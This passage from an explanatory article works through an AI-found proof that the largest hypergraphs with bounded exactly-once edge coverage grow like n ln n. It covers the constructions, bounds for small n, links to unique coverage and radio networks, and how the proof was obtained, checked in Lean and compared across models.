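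With N = t − 1, the identity gives t/(t − m) = t/i. The sum in brackets leaves out the first term, so it equals t/i − 1 = m/i. Exactly cm added vertices therefore count, the most the frame condition allows, so every row in the table for t = 5 comes to exactly 60.

### From one step to a growth rate

There are C(t, s) supports of size s. Multiplying this by c/C(t−1, s−1) gives tc/s, so the number of added vertices is

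tc(1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t) = tc(h_t − 1).

If each block is a witness with H(c) vertices, we get the recurrence

H(tc) ≥ t·H(c) + tc(h_t − 1).

It is easier to solve after dividing by tc:

H(tc)/(tc) ≥ H(c)/c + h_t − 1.

So each time n is multiplied by t, the number of vertices divided by n rises by at least h_t − 1. With ten blocks, this increase is at least 1.929.

Let L be the smallest capacity allowed for a given t. The capacities tL, t²L and so on are also multiples of L, so we can repeat the step as often as we like. After r steps, n = t^r × L and H(n)/n is at least r(h_t − 1). The number of steps is r = (ln n − ln L)/ln t. For fixed t, ln L is a constant, so the leading term of the lower bound is

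((h_t − 1)/ln t) × n ln n.

This argument covers only values of n of the form t^r × L. For other values, we fix a large whole number Q and start from capacity qL, where q is a whole number between Q and tQ. For every large enough n, some number of the form t^r × qL is at most n and less than n/Q below it. A witness for that smaller number also works for n, so rounding lowers the bound by a fraction of only about 1/Q. Since Q can be arbitrarily large, the coefficient stays the same for all n. In its answer, GPT-5.4 Pro states a smaller error of O(n), with a constant that depends on t.

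| Blocks, t | h_t − 1 | Coefficient of n ln n | Limiting ratio of the bound to k_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.083 | 0.781 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 1.929 | 0.838 | 1.161 |
| 20 | 2.598 | 0.867 | 1.202 |
| 100 | 4.187 | 0.909 | 1.261 |

Because h_t is close to ln t + 0.577, the coefficient is close to 1 − 0.423/ln t. It tends to 1 very slowly. A coefficient of 0.95 requires about 4,700 blocks, and 0.99 requires about 2 × 10¹⁸.

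No single value of t gives a coefficient of 1, but the theorem doesn't need one. To prove that H(n) is eventually above 0.99 n ln n, we fix a t whose coefficient is slightly greater than 0.99, and the bound then holds for all large enough n. The same argument works for any number below 1. Brian and Larson's upper bound prevents the ratio of H(n) to n ln n from staying above any number greater than 1. Therefore

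H(n)/(n ln n) → 1,

which is their conjecture. It follows that H(n)/k_n tends to 2 ln 2, or about 1.386.

### Where the remaining vertices are lost

The slow approach to 1 comes from treating all the edges in a block alike. Suppose every block has c edges, so the new hypergraph has n = tc edges. A vertex shared by s blocks then has degree sc, and there are n/s such vertices. The ideal hypergraph in the upper-bound proof has n/k vertices of every degree k, including degrees that are not multiples of c. For large c, the two hypergraphs compare as follows.

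| Degrees | Ideal number of vertices | Number added | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + 1 to 2c | 0.693n | 0.500n | 0.193n |
| 2c + 1 to 3c | 0.405n | 0.333n | 0.072n |
| 3c + 1 to 4c | 0.288n | 0.250n | 0.038n |
| 4c + 1 to 5c | 0.223n | 0.200n | 0.023n |

The shortfalls decrease so quickly that they would add up to only about 0.423n even if the table continued forever. This sum is the source of the 0.423 in the coefficient. One round of joining therefore loses less than about 0.423n vertices, however many blocks it joins. Building up to n takes about ln n/ln t rounds, so joining more blocks at a time means fewer rounds and a smaller total loss.

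The old trees lose only 0.193n per round, but each round just doubles n. With 100 blocks, each round loses about 0.418n but multiplies n by 100. The old trees would need between six and seven rounds to grow that much, and would lose about 1.28n in total.

A different choice of shared vertices can't reduce the loss within a round. The random-order argument that limits four-block frames works for every t and gives an upper bound of n(h_t − 1) shared vertices. GPT-5.4 Pro's frame has exactly that many.

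### Why a single large frame is not enough

Divisibility prevents a single frame, without any rounds of substitution, from reaching the upper bound. The frame is the ideal fractional hypergraph from the upper-bound proof, scaled up to whole numbers. It has n × h_t vertices for a limit of n = tc, so it would reach the upper bound if t could equal n. GPT-5.4 Pro's answer goes from the frame to the recurrence without making this comparison.

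The capacity c must be a multiple of L, the least common multiple of row t − 1 of Pascal's triangle. Farhi (2009) proved in *An identity involving the least common multiple of binomial coefficients* that L equals the least common multiple of 1, 2, ..., t, divided by t. The limit n = tc is therefore a multiple of every whole number from 1 to t. For t = 5, n must be a multiple of 60. The smallest possible n grows rapidly with t.

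| Edges in the frame, t | Smallest possible n | Vertices divided by n | Upper bound divided by n | Share of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2.08 | 3.10 | 67% |
| 10 | 2,520 | 2.93 | 8.41 | 35% |
| 20 | 232,792,560 | 3.60 | 19.84 | 18% |
| 100 | About 7 × 10⁴⁰ | 5.19 | 94.62 | 5.5% |

Hong (2009) recalls in *Nair's and Farhi's identities involving the least common multiple of binomial coefficients* that the natural logarithm of the least common multiple of 1, 2, ..., t grows like t, which is equivalent to the prime number theorem. A single frame can therefore have at most about ln n edges, so its number of vertices, n × h_t, grows only like n ln ln n, much more slowly than even the old bound k_n. A simpler result gives the same growth rate. Farhi has a short proof that the least common multiple is at least 2^(t−1), which limits t to about log₂ n.

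Rounding the weights down to whole numbers doesn't solve the problem. With 100 blocks of capacity one million, a support of size 5 should get about a quarter of a vertex, because C(99, 4) is 3,764,376. After rounding down, supports of 5 to 96 blocks would get no vertices.

Recursion keeps t fixed, so the divisibility condition stays the same while the number of edges grows. With t = 5, one round turns 12-edge witnesses for n = 12 into a 60-edge witness for n = 60. A single frame with 60 edges would need a limit of at least 9.7 × 10²⁴ and at least one vertex for each of the about 10¹⁸ non-empty sets of edges. The five-block step uses only 26 supports and gets high degrees by putting each new vertex into whole blocks of 12 edges.

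Divisibility still limits how quickly t can increase with n. A round with 100 blocks is possible only from about n = 7 × 10⁴⁰, so smaller hypergraphs need fewer blocks or a modified frame. The argument above leaves out vertices added below the starting capacity L, a loss of roughly tn vertices because ln L is about t. The later rounds together lose about 0.423 n ln n/ln t. If t grows like ln n/ln ln n, both losses are at most a fixed multiple of n ln n/ln ln n. The lower bound is then n ln n minus a term of that size, and this term is much larger than the 0.577n in the upper bound.

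### Why the two bounds meet

Brian wrote in comments on Epoch AI's problem page that he wanted to better understand why the upper and lower bounds match so well. One likely reason is a symmetry between vertices and choices of edges.

In a frame, let A be the support of a vertex, or a single block if the vertex is private. Let I be the set of blocks whose edges we choose. The vertex counts if and only if A and I share exactly one block. This condition is symmetric in A and I.

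In Brian and Larson's proof, the weight for deleting j of n edges is 1/C(n−1, j). Choosing i edges means deleting n − i, so the weight for choosing i edges is 1/C(n−1, i−1). These weights give every vertex the same total, whatever its degree. The construction gives every support of size s a number of vertices proportional to 1/C(t−1, s−1), which makes the number of vertices that count the same for every choice. By the symmetry, the two calculations are the same with supports and choices exchanged.

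The two proofs depend on the same identity. The fractions in the upper-bound proof add up to n/k for a vertex of degree k in a hypergraph with n edges, and those in the construction add up to t/i for a choice of i edges in a frame with t edges. Replacing n and k with t and i, and listing the terms in the opposite order, turns the first sum into the second.

Linear programming, the study of maximising a quantity subject to linear inequalities, gives a more general way to see this. If we allow fractions of a vertex, finding the largest hypergraph with t edges is a linear program with one variable for each possible support and one inequality for each choice of edges. Every linear program has a dual, which is the problem of finding the best weights for combining its inequalities into an upper bound. Brian and Larson's proof does this for the hypergraph problem. Because of the symmetry, both programs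 have the same table of coefficients. A set of numbers that turns every inequality into an equality in one program therefore does the same in the other, after rescaling, and the two optimal values are equal.

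## What does the solution give for particular values of n?

The limit theorem doesn't give a value for any particular n, because it leaves out smaller terms that still matter. For example, the old trees have slightly more than n ln n vertices at n = 20 (60, compared with about 59.9) and at n = 32 (112, compared with about 110.9).

The same applies to the ratio of H(n) to k_n, which tends to about 1.386. Since H(16) is at most 54 and k_16 = 48, the ratio at n = 16 is at most 1.125. So H(n) ≥ c·k_n cannot hold for every n ≥ 15 if c is above 1.125, although larger constants work once n is large enough.

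The proof of the theorem uses frames with many blocks, but these are too large for small n. For n around 20, the result depends on frames with a few blocks and on how good the smaller witnesses are.

### From the recurrence to a list of edges

The Python program in GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer, in the transcript that Epoch AI published, shows how the recurrence produces an actual hypergraph. For n = 6, the program first compares the two-block option, which gives 13 vertices, with the four-block option, which splits 6 into 1, 1, 2 and 2 and gives 14. It records the second because it is larger. (In a tie, it keeps the two-block option.)

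It then builds the four blocks and numbers their edges consecutively. Block 1 has edge 1, block 2 has edge 2, block 3 has edges 3 and 4, and block 4 has edges 5 and 6. The program counts edges from 0, but the result is the same. Adding the six shared vertices gives the following list.

| Where the vertex comes from | Vertex | Edges that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 2 |
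| Block 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Block 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Block 3 | 5 | 3, 4 |
| Block 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Block 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Block 4 | 8 | 5, 6 |
| Shared by blocks 1 and 2 | 9 | 1, 2 |
| Shared by blocks 3 and 4 | 10 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Shared by blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 11 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Shared by blocks 1, 2 and 4 | 12 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Shared by all four blocks | 13, 14 | All six |

The last step is to read this table in the other direction and list the vertices in each edge:

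{1,9,11,12,13,14}, {2,9,11,12,13,14}, {3,5,10,11,13,14}, {4,5,10,11,13,14}, {6,8,10,12,13,14}, {7,8,10,12,13,14}

Every edge has six vertices. Choosing edges 1, 3 and 5, for instance, also counts six vertices, namely 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

This is the same hypergraph as Page's witness for n = 6, apart from the numbering. The edges form three pairs, and vertices 9, 5 and 8 each belong to one pair. Vertices 10, 11 and 12 each belong to two of the pairs, and 13 and 14 belong to all three.

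For larger n, the program reuses witnesses it has built. At n = 12, for example, it joins two copies of this witness, after adding 6 to the second copy's edge numbers to keep the two sets of edges separate.

### The first answer compared with the earlier bounds

The first answer gives only a few values of A_n, the number of vertices in its construction, but the others follow from its recurrence. The table compares the values of A_n with the lower and upper bounds in Epoch AI's write-up of the problem.

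| n | k_n | Page's bound | A_n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 49 | 54 |
| 17 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 58 |
| 18 | 53 | 56 | 55 | 62 |
| 19 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 67 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 62 | 71 |
| 21 | 63 | 66 | 66 | 76 |
| 22 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 81 |
| 23 | 71 | 74 | 75 | 85 |
| 24 | 76 | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| 25 | 79 | 82 | 84 | 95 |

The first answer beats k_n in every row, as the task required, but it falls below Page's earlier bound at n = 18, 20 and 22. At n = 20, the program joins two 26-vertex witnesses for n = 10 and adds ten vertices. Using two copies of Page's 27-vertex witness for n = 10 instead would give 64 vertices, the same as Page's bound for n = 20.

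From n = 15 to n = 100, A_n is below Page's bound at 18 values of n, the last of which is 84, and never by more than two vertices. At n = 100, the new construction has 444 vertices, compared with 436 for Page's and 416 for the tree, and the upper bound is 518.

### Better blocks give better bounds

The substitution lemma works with any witness as a block, including those found by other methods, but the program doesn't use those. For n = 7, for example, it uses 16 vertices, although Ostrea's search had found a witness with 17.

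The recurrence in GPT-5.4 Pro's third answer already gives a better bound at n = 18. Take three copies of the 14-vertex witness for n = 6. Then add three vertices for each pair of blocks and six vertices shared by all three blocks. This makes

3·14 + 9 + 6 = 57

vertices, one more than Page's construction. With one edge chosen in one block, the count is at most 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. With one edge in each of two blocks, the blocks contribute at most 12 and the pairs contribute 6, which is again 18. With all three blocks in use, no shared vertex counts.

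Replacing one of the three blocks with Ostrea's 17-vertex witness gives a hypergraph for n = 19. The limit and the new block's maximum contribution both rise by one, while the shared vertices stay the same. The hypergraph therefore has 14 + 14 + 17 + 15 = 60 vertices.

For n = 21, all three blocks can be copies of Ostrea's witness. This leaves room for 17 shared vertices: four for one pair of blocks, three for each of the other two pairs, and seven for all three blocks. A single edge meets at most 14 of these, and its block contributes at most 7, so the count is at most 21. For two edges from different blocks, the count includes at most seven shared vertices and 14 others, so it is also at most 21. This hypergraph has 3·17 + 17 = 68 vertices, two more than either Page's construction or GPT-5.4 Pro's program gives.

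GPT-5.4 Pro also searched for better witnesses itself, for every n from 15 to 25. Near the end of the transcript, it describes the search and provides a function that returns the resulting hypergraphs. The compositional search looked for good ways to combine smaller witnesses instead of trying every possible hypergraph. GPT-5.4 Pro called the results "best found" and did not claim that they were the largest possible.

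GPT-5.4 Pro exhaustively checked the hypergraphs for n = 15, 17 and 21. If each has n edges, that is about 33,000, 131,000 and 2.1 million sets of edges. For the other values, it relied on the rule for combining blocks, which guarantees that the counts stay within the limit. It suggested using these hypergraphs for n from 15 to 25 and the general construction for larger n.

### One vertex short of 66

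The later bound in *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, H(n) ≥ (26/25)·k_n for every n ≥ 15, improves on the first answer at several small values. Since H(n) is a whole number, we can round the right side up. At n = 15 the right side is 44.72, so H(15) is at least 45, the target in Epoch AI's estimate for a brute-force search. The bound gives 50 vertices at n = 16 and, without rounding, 52 at n = 17, one more than the first answer's 51.

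At n = 20 the formula gives only 63, which is less than Page's 64, but the construction behind it proves that H(20) ≥ 65. This is one vertex short of the 66 required by the earlier "single challenge".

A frame with five blocks is one way to reach 65, and it is small enough to check by hand. Each block is the eight-vertex witness for n = 4, so the blocks have 40 vertices in total. The other 25 vertices are:

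- One for each of the ten pairs of blocks.
- One for each triple that has two of blocks 1, 2 and 3 and one of blocks 4 and 5, which makes six.
- One for each set of four blocks that includes both 4 and 5, which makes three.
- Six shared by all five blocks.

By the substitution lemma, we only need to check the 31 non-empty choices of blocks, with each block contributing its full capacity of 4.

| Blocks in use | Number of such choices | Blocks' own vertices | Shared vertices that count | Count |
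|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one block | 5 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Two of blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Blocks 4 and 5 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| One of 1, 2, 3 with one of 4, 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Any other three blocks | 9 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Any four blocks | 5 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| All five blocks | 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

No count is above 20, and the hypergraph has 20 edges, so it would have met every condition of the single challenge except the number of vertices.

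Rearranging the shared vertices cannot produce the missing 66th vertex. The random-order argument limits the shared vertices for these five blocks to 20 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 25.7, so 25 is the maximum. The blocks can't be larger either, because H(4) is exactly 8. A witness with 66 vertices would need blocks of other sizes or a different kind of construction.

With the constructions above, the lower bounds for n from 15 to 21 are as follows.

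| n | Lower bound | How to obtain it | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | The 26/25 bound | 49 |
| 16 | 50 | The 26/25 bound | 54 |
| 17 | 52 | The 26/25 bound | 58 |
| 18 | 57 | Three 14-vertex blocks | 62 |
| 19 | 60 | Two 14-vertex blocks and one with 17 | 67 |
| 20 | 65 | Five eight-vertex blocks | 71 |
| 21 | 68 | Three 17-vertex blocks | 76 |

None of these bounds determines H(n) exactly, and the gaps range from four to eight vertices. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page for the problem did not link to a witness for H(20) ≥ 66.

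One possible way to reach 66 would be to find a witness for n = 10 with 28 vertices. Joining two copies of it with Brian and Larson's original step would give 10 + 28 + 28 = 66. Page's construction for n = 10 has 27 vertices, and the upper bound is 29.

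## What does the result change for infinite series and for exact coverage?

The theorem also guarantees that in any large finite hypergraph with N vertices, none of them isolated, some set of edges covers at least about N/ln N vertices exactly once. If N/ln N were multiplied by any constant greater than 1, the guarantee would fail for some large hypergraphs.

The guarantee follows from Brian and Larson's upper bound. If n is the largest exactly-once count in the hypergraph, then N is at most n·h_n, and solving for n gives roughly N/ln N. For N ≥ 6, n is at least N/ln N and can be well above it. For N = 1,000, N/ln N is about 145, but the guarantee is 175, because 174·h_174 is just under 999.

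GPT-5.4 Pro's construction proves that the constant 1 is the best possible. For any constant above 1, say 1.01, and every large enough N, there is a hypergraph with N vertices in which no choice covers more than 1.01·N/ln N vertices exactly once. The old trees alone did not rule out a guarantee up to 39 percent higher.

For moderate N, there is still a gap between the bounds. Page's construction for n = 206 has 1,005 vertices, and deleting five of them cannot raise any count, so the best guarantee for 1,000 vertices is between 175 and 206.

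### What follows for series and ideals

Among any 519 conditionally convergent series, there are 101 that a single index set sends to infinity, because ß(101) ≤ I(101) ≤ H(100) + 1 and H(100) is at most 518. A better upper bound on H(100) could lower 519, but not below 445, because GPT-5.4 Pro's first program builds a witness with 444 vertices for n = 100. The number of series actually needed might be far smaller, since the lower bound 2n − 5 is only 197 for n = 101.

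Likewise, for large n, any upper bound on I(n) or ß(n) derived from H(n) has a leading term of at least n ln n. A proof of a smaller bound has to use the signs, which the hypergraph leaves out.

The new witnesses don't raise the lower bounds on I(n) or ß(n) either. Raising the bound on I(n) would require assigning signs to the edges so that, for every choice of rows, few columns have exactly one of the two signs in those rows.

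### Can the new hypergraphs carry signs?

Two signs are enough in the trees because each join involves only two branches, which have opposite signs on the trunk. When a join involves four blocks, some of them must have the same sign.

The frame with 13 shared vertices shows how restrictive this is. It has four blocks of capacity 3 and a limit of 12. Suppose that each added column has the same sign in every row of a block. When the chosen rows come from two blocks, those blocks can contribute six good columns of their own, so the limit allows at most six good added columns. The total over the six pairs of blocks is therefore at most 36.

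Without signs, the total is exactly 36. With signs, each of the four columns shared by three blocks has the same sign in two of them, so it is also good for that pair. Each of the three columns shared by all four blocks is good for at least two pairs. For any choice of signs, the total is therefore at least 36 + 4 + 6 = 46, so some pair exceeds its limit.

Other supports don't improve on the old binary step, which adds 12 columns in two rounds. For every support and every way to assign both signs, an added column is good at least six times across the four single blocks and the six pairs. The limits allow 4 × 9 + 6 × 6 = 72 in total, so there can be at most 12 added columns.

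Joining three blocks can beat the trees for some n. Take three copies, A, B and C, of the eight-column table for n = 4, in which no choice of rows gives more than four good columns. Then add nine columns with these signs:

| Number of columns | Rows of A | Rows of B | Rows of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | blank |
| 1 | + | blank | − |
| 1 | blank | + | − |
| 2 | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | + |
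| 2 | + | + | − |

If the rows come from one block, at most 4 of that block's columns and 8 of the added columns are good. If they come from two blocks, at most 8 of those blocks' columns and 4 of the added columns are good. If they come from all three blocks, every added column contains both signs, so at most 12 columns are good. The table has 24 + 9 = 33 columns, and no choice of rows gives more than 12 good ones, which proves that I(13) ≥ 34. The tree bound, k_12 + 1, is 33.

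Brian and Larson wrote that they knew of no case where I(n) is larger than k_(n−1) + 1 or smaller than H(n−1) + 1, but they suspected that both happen. The 33-column table is an example where I(n) is larger than k_(n−1) + 1.

### A direct upper bound on I(n)

For large n, signs cannot improve much on what the trees already give. Brian and Larson's paper bounds I(n) from above only through H(n), but averaging directly over the rows of signs gives an upper bound with a smaller leading term.

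Take a full table with N columns in which no choice of rows gives more than n good columns. One row with a + and one with a − is enough to keep a column full, so we can discard all but at most 2N rows. Now choose rows at random, leaving out each row independently with probability y. A column with p plus signs and q minus signs is good if we leave out all its minus signs but not all its plus signs, or the reverse. The probability of this is

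y^p + y^q − 2y^(p+q).

Let m be the average of p and q. Since y^p + y^q is at least 2y^m, the probability is at least

2(y^m − y^(2m)).

We then repeat the experiment with y², y⁴ and so on, squaring each time. The term subtracted in one round is added in the next, so nearly everything cancels in the sum over rounds. If y^m starts close to 1 and ends close to 0, the sum is close to 2. Each column is therefore good in at least nearly two rounds on average. Each round has at most n good columns, so with r rounds, 2N is at most slightly more than rn.

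The last step is to count the rounds, r. In every column, m is between 1 and N. If y starts at 1 − ε/N for some small ε, then y^m starts at 1 − ε or more in every column. After log₂ N squarings of y, plus a further number that depends only on ε, y^m is below ε in every column. So r is about log₂ N, which has the same leading term as log₂ n because N is at most n·h_n. Therefore N is at most about ½ n log₂ n.

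The trees have the same leading term, so I(n) grows like ½ n log₂ n, or about 0.72 n ln n. The trees are therefore optimal to leading order for the sign problem, although they fall short by more than a quarter for hypergraphs. No choice of signs on GPT-5.4 Pro's witnesses could preserve their gain in the leading term.

Together with the new lower bound on H(n), this also confirms the other half of what Brian and Larson suspected. I(n) is smaller than H(n−1) + 1 for all large n, and the ratio of I(n) to H(n) tends to about 0.72. Even the first answer's 8 percent gain over k_n would have proved that the two differ.

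Since ß(n) ≤ I(n), the number of series needed is also at most about 0.72 n ln n for large n. The lower-order terms in this argument are large, and at n = 101 it gives no bound better than 519. The best lower bound for ß(n) here is still 2n − 5, so its order of growth is known only to lie between n and n log n.

### The same count in computer science

Computer scientists study the exactly-once count as unique coverage. Demaine, Feige and colleagues (2006) defined the unique coverage problem in *Combination Can Be Hard*, which is to choose sets from a given collection so that as many elements as possible lie in exactly one chosen set. In hypergraph notation, the task is to maximise u(P).

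Their motivation was the placement of mobile-phone base stations. A client within range of two stations suffers interference, so the simplest model counts only clients within range of exactly one. The aim is to find a good choice of stations for a given map, whereas H(n) describes how poor the best choice can be over all possible maps.

A logarithmic loss requires elements of many different degrees. If every element lies in exactly two sets, keeping each set with probability ½ covers half of the elements exactly once on average. For the general case, Demaine and colleagues group together the elements with degrees from 2^i to 2^(i+1) − 1. They take the largest group and keep each set with probability 1/2^i, which covers each element of that group exactly once with probability at least about 1/e².

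This gives the logarithmic order but a poor constant. According to *Maximum Unique Coverage on Streams* (Cervenjak, Gan and colleagues, 2024), it implies that ℓ sets together contain at most 10.66 ln(ℓ + 1) times as many elements as the best selection from them covers exactly once. The paper lowers this factor to h_ℓ, which is at most ln ℓ + 1.

Their algorithm stops if the whole collection covers at least 1/h_ℓ of the elements exactly once. Otherwise it discards the set with the fewest elements that lie in no other set, and repeats the test with the remaining ℓ − 1 sets. The discarded set has at most 1/ℓ of the elements that lie in only one set, so discarding it reduces the total number of elements only slightly. By induction, the final collection covers at least 1/h_ℓ of the original elements exactly once.

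The random-order argument for Brian and Larson's upper bound gives the same factor, but the algorithm also finds a suitable choice of edges quickly, without trying every possible choice.

The factor h_ℓ cannot be improved for any ℓ, because GPT-5.4 Pro's frames reach it exactly. The frame with four edges has 25 vertices and no count above 12, and 25/12 is h_4. A single frame is enough because the number of elements doesn't matter here, as it does for H(n).

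Cervenjak and colleagues also bound the loss by 2 ln d plus smaller terms, where d is the largest set size. The coefficient of ln d cannot be reduced below 1, because the full construction has about n ln n vertices in total and at most n in each edge.

### Radio networks and an earlier tree

In a radio network, a node receives a message only if exactly one of its neighbours transmits. Chlamtac and Weinstein's spokesmen election problem is to choose which of the nodes that already have a message should transmit, so that as many others as possible receive it. This is unique coverage again, with each possible transmitter treated as the set of nodes it can reach.

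*Wireless Expanders* (Attali, Parter and colleagues, 2018) reports that Chlamtac and Weinstein could always reach at least |N|/log|S| of the |N| receivers, where |S| is the number of possible transmitters. This bound has the right order, but the account does not give the base of the logarithm, so we can't tell from it whether the constant was sharp. If the base is 2, the guarantee is about 31 percent too low for large |S|. If the logarithm is natural, the leading term is right, but the guarantee cannot hold exactly because h_ℓ is always larger than ln ℓ.

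Chlamtac and Weinstein also gave an example where no choice does better than |N|/log|S|, but it needs at least on the order of |S|! receivers, so the loss is only about log log|N| in terms of the number of receivers. A single frame from GPT-5.4 Pro's construction has the same weakness, because its number of vertices grows exponentially with its number of edges.

Attali and colleagues closed this gap, up to a constant factor, with what they call a core graph. When the number of transmitters, s, is a power of 2, the core graph is Brian and Larson's tree for n = 2s without the vertices at its tips. It has s log₂(2s) receivers, and no choice of transmitters reaches more than 2s − 1 of them.

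For s = 2, the core graph has the edges {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, which remain after we remove vertices 1, 2, 7 and 8 from the eight-vertex witness and merge the edges that become identical. It appeared in February 2018, about a year and a half before Brian and Larson submitted their paper. It has the same leading term as k_n, so its constant is not sharp. Attali and colleagues needed only the logarithmic order for their results on networks.

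The sharp constant is less informative about broadcasting to a whole network, which takes many rounds. Suppose a source first informs all the transmitters, which then have to inform the vertices of a witness for H(n). Each round reaches at most n receivers, so a witness with about n ln n vertices needs at least about ln n rounds. In 1991, Alon, Bar-Noy and colleagues proved in *A lower bound for radio broadcast* that some networks of radius 2 need on the order of log² N rounds, where N is the number of nodes. In those networks, every shorter sequence of choices must fail to inform all the nodes, which is a stronger requirement than limiting how many receivers any single choice reaches.

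The new theorem also does not directly change how hard unique coverage is to compute. Demaine and colleagues proved, under assumptions from complexity theory, that every efficient algorithm falls short of the best choice on some inputs by a factor of at least some positive power of log n. Their hard inputs may have a very good choice that is difficult to find. In a witness for H(n), even the best choice is poor, so an algorithm that covers 1/h_ℓ of the elements is close to the best.

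## How was the solution found, checked and judged?

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution in one conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI published the transcript, which includes both the pair's messages and the model's answers. Barreto and Price set the problem and asked for stronger results, but didn't suggest a construction or a proof.

According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Barreto was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and Price, the amateur in the headline, occasionally worked with him. In late 2025, they had started giving ChatGPT open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen at random from a website.

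### The conversation

The first message restated Epoch AI's task, with the same definitions, output format and requirement at n = 15. It told the model not to search the internet and described the task as a test of whether it could find "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions". It didn't mention that the problem was open.

Unlike Epoch AI, Barreto and Price also asked for "a full solution" in their prompt. This may be why the first answer contained a proof as well as code.

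| What Barreto and Price sent | What GPT-5.4 Pro supplied |
|---|---|
| The task | The substitution lemma, the four-block frame, the bound (57/56)·k_n and the program |
| A question about the asymptotics of the new construction | The growth rate (13/24)·n log₂ n |
| A link to Brian and Larson's paper, with a note that a better constant was conjectured, and a question about how far the constant could go | Frames with any number of blocks, and the proof that the constant can come as close to 1 as one likes |
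| A request for witnesses for n from 15 to 25 | A search for good ways to combine smaller witnesses |
| A request for a self-contained report, detailed enough for a journal's reviewers | A PDF, its source file and code for generating witnesses |

The message with the link to the paper influenced the final result most. GPT-5.4 Pro's second answer had given the long-run gain of 8.3 percent but hadn't suggested that more blocks might do better. Barreto and Price's next question led to the proof of the conjecture, which Epoch AI's task didn't require.

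The paper also gave the model a target, because it contains both the conjecture and the matching upper bound. The proof of that bound uses the same reciprocal weights as the model's general construction, so the paper may have helped the model find the general formula. But the four-block frame in the first answer already fits this formula.

GPT-5.4 Pro produced that frame before Barreto and Price sent the link. It may have seen the paper during training, since the preprint dates from 2019, but Brian and Larson's own construction only joins two witnesses at a time. The first answer lists the 13 shared vertices and states that "a direct check" confirms the condition, but it doesn't explain how the model found the frame.

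The only mathematics in the users' messages to the model is the problem, the paper and the existence of a conjecture, so the transcript doesn't support the idea that they steered it towards the answer. A reader's comment under Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* had compared the result to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language, and suggested that people had kept prompting until the model produced a solution. Another user, Geby Jaff, also obtained an AI solution shortly after the first.

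Epoch AI says that a problem counts as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. In September 2026 it added a separate label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but people actively directed it. In late November the page for the H(n) problem still had the label "Solved (AI)".

The transcript only partly shows how hard the solution was to obtain. Drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list common gaps in the evidence about AI and open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, including unreported failures, undisclosed costs and unpublished prompts. Here the prompts are public, but Epoch AI didn't state in its announcement how many attempts Barreto and Price made or what they cost.

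### Checking the proof

Brian, who had contributed the problem to the collection, confirmed the solution. The general theorem needed a human check because Epoch AI's verifier can only test examples. When a problem asks for a construction for every n, Epoch AI runs the proposed algorithm on values of n for which nobody knew a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

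Math Inc, a company that develops AI for formal mathematics, then produced a Lean version of the lower-bound argument. Reservoir's *FrontierMathOpenHypergraphs* (2026), an entry in an index of Lean packages, dates the release to 13 March 2026. According to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, the code has about 6,300 lines and is based on GPT-5.4 Pro's informal proof. It covers the substitution lemma, the 26/25 bound and the lower bound for each fixed number of blocks, which gives the lower-bound half of the n ln n theorem.

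The Lean code doesn't include Brian and Larson's upper bound, so the theorem relies on their 2021 paper in the *European Journal of Combinatorics* for that half. This leaves little doubt, because the averaging proof is short enough to check by hand.

Lean checks that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions match the ones mathematicians intended. Someone still has to compare the repository's definitions of a partition, H(n) and k_n with those in Brian and Larson's paper, which is much less work than checking the whole proof. The repository also includes a paper and a "blueprint", a document that sets out the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

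Some of those involved had links to OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.4 Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Barreto has said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team. OpenAI is also the only organisation that has bought access to Epoch AI's verifiers. Neither fact affects whether the proof is correct, and a verifier contains no solution that a model could copy.

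### Could other models solve it?

Earlier attempts by GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think failed to solve the full problem, according to an archived copy of Epoch AI's problem page. GPT-5.2 Pro didn't solve the warm-up either. Across the whole collection of problems, these models sometimes tried numerical optimisation where a conceptual approach was probably necessary, and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open.

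Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had also failed at first, solving none of the open problems when Epoch AI tested it.

After Barreto and Price's success, Epoch AI finished building a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and manages its work on a long task. Epoch AI then ran six models on the problem, four times each.

| Model | Successful attempts out of four |
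|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI added the last three models to find out which model could have solved the problem first. It couldn't test Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available.

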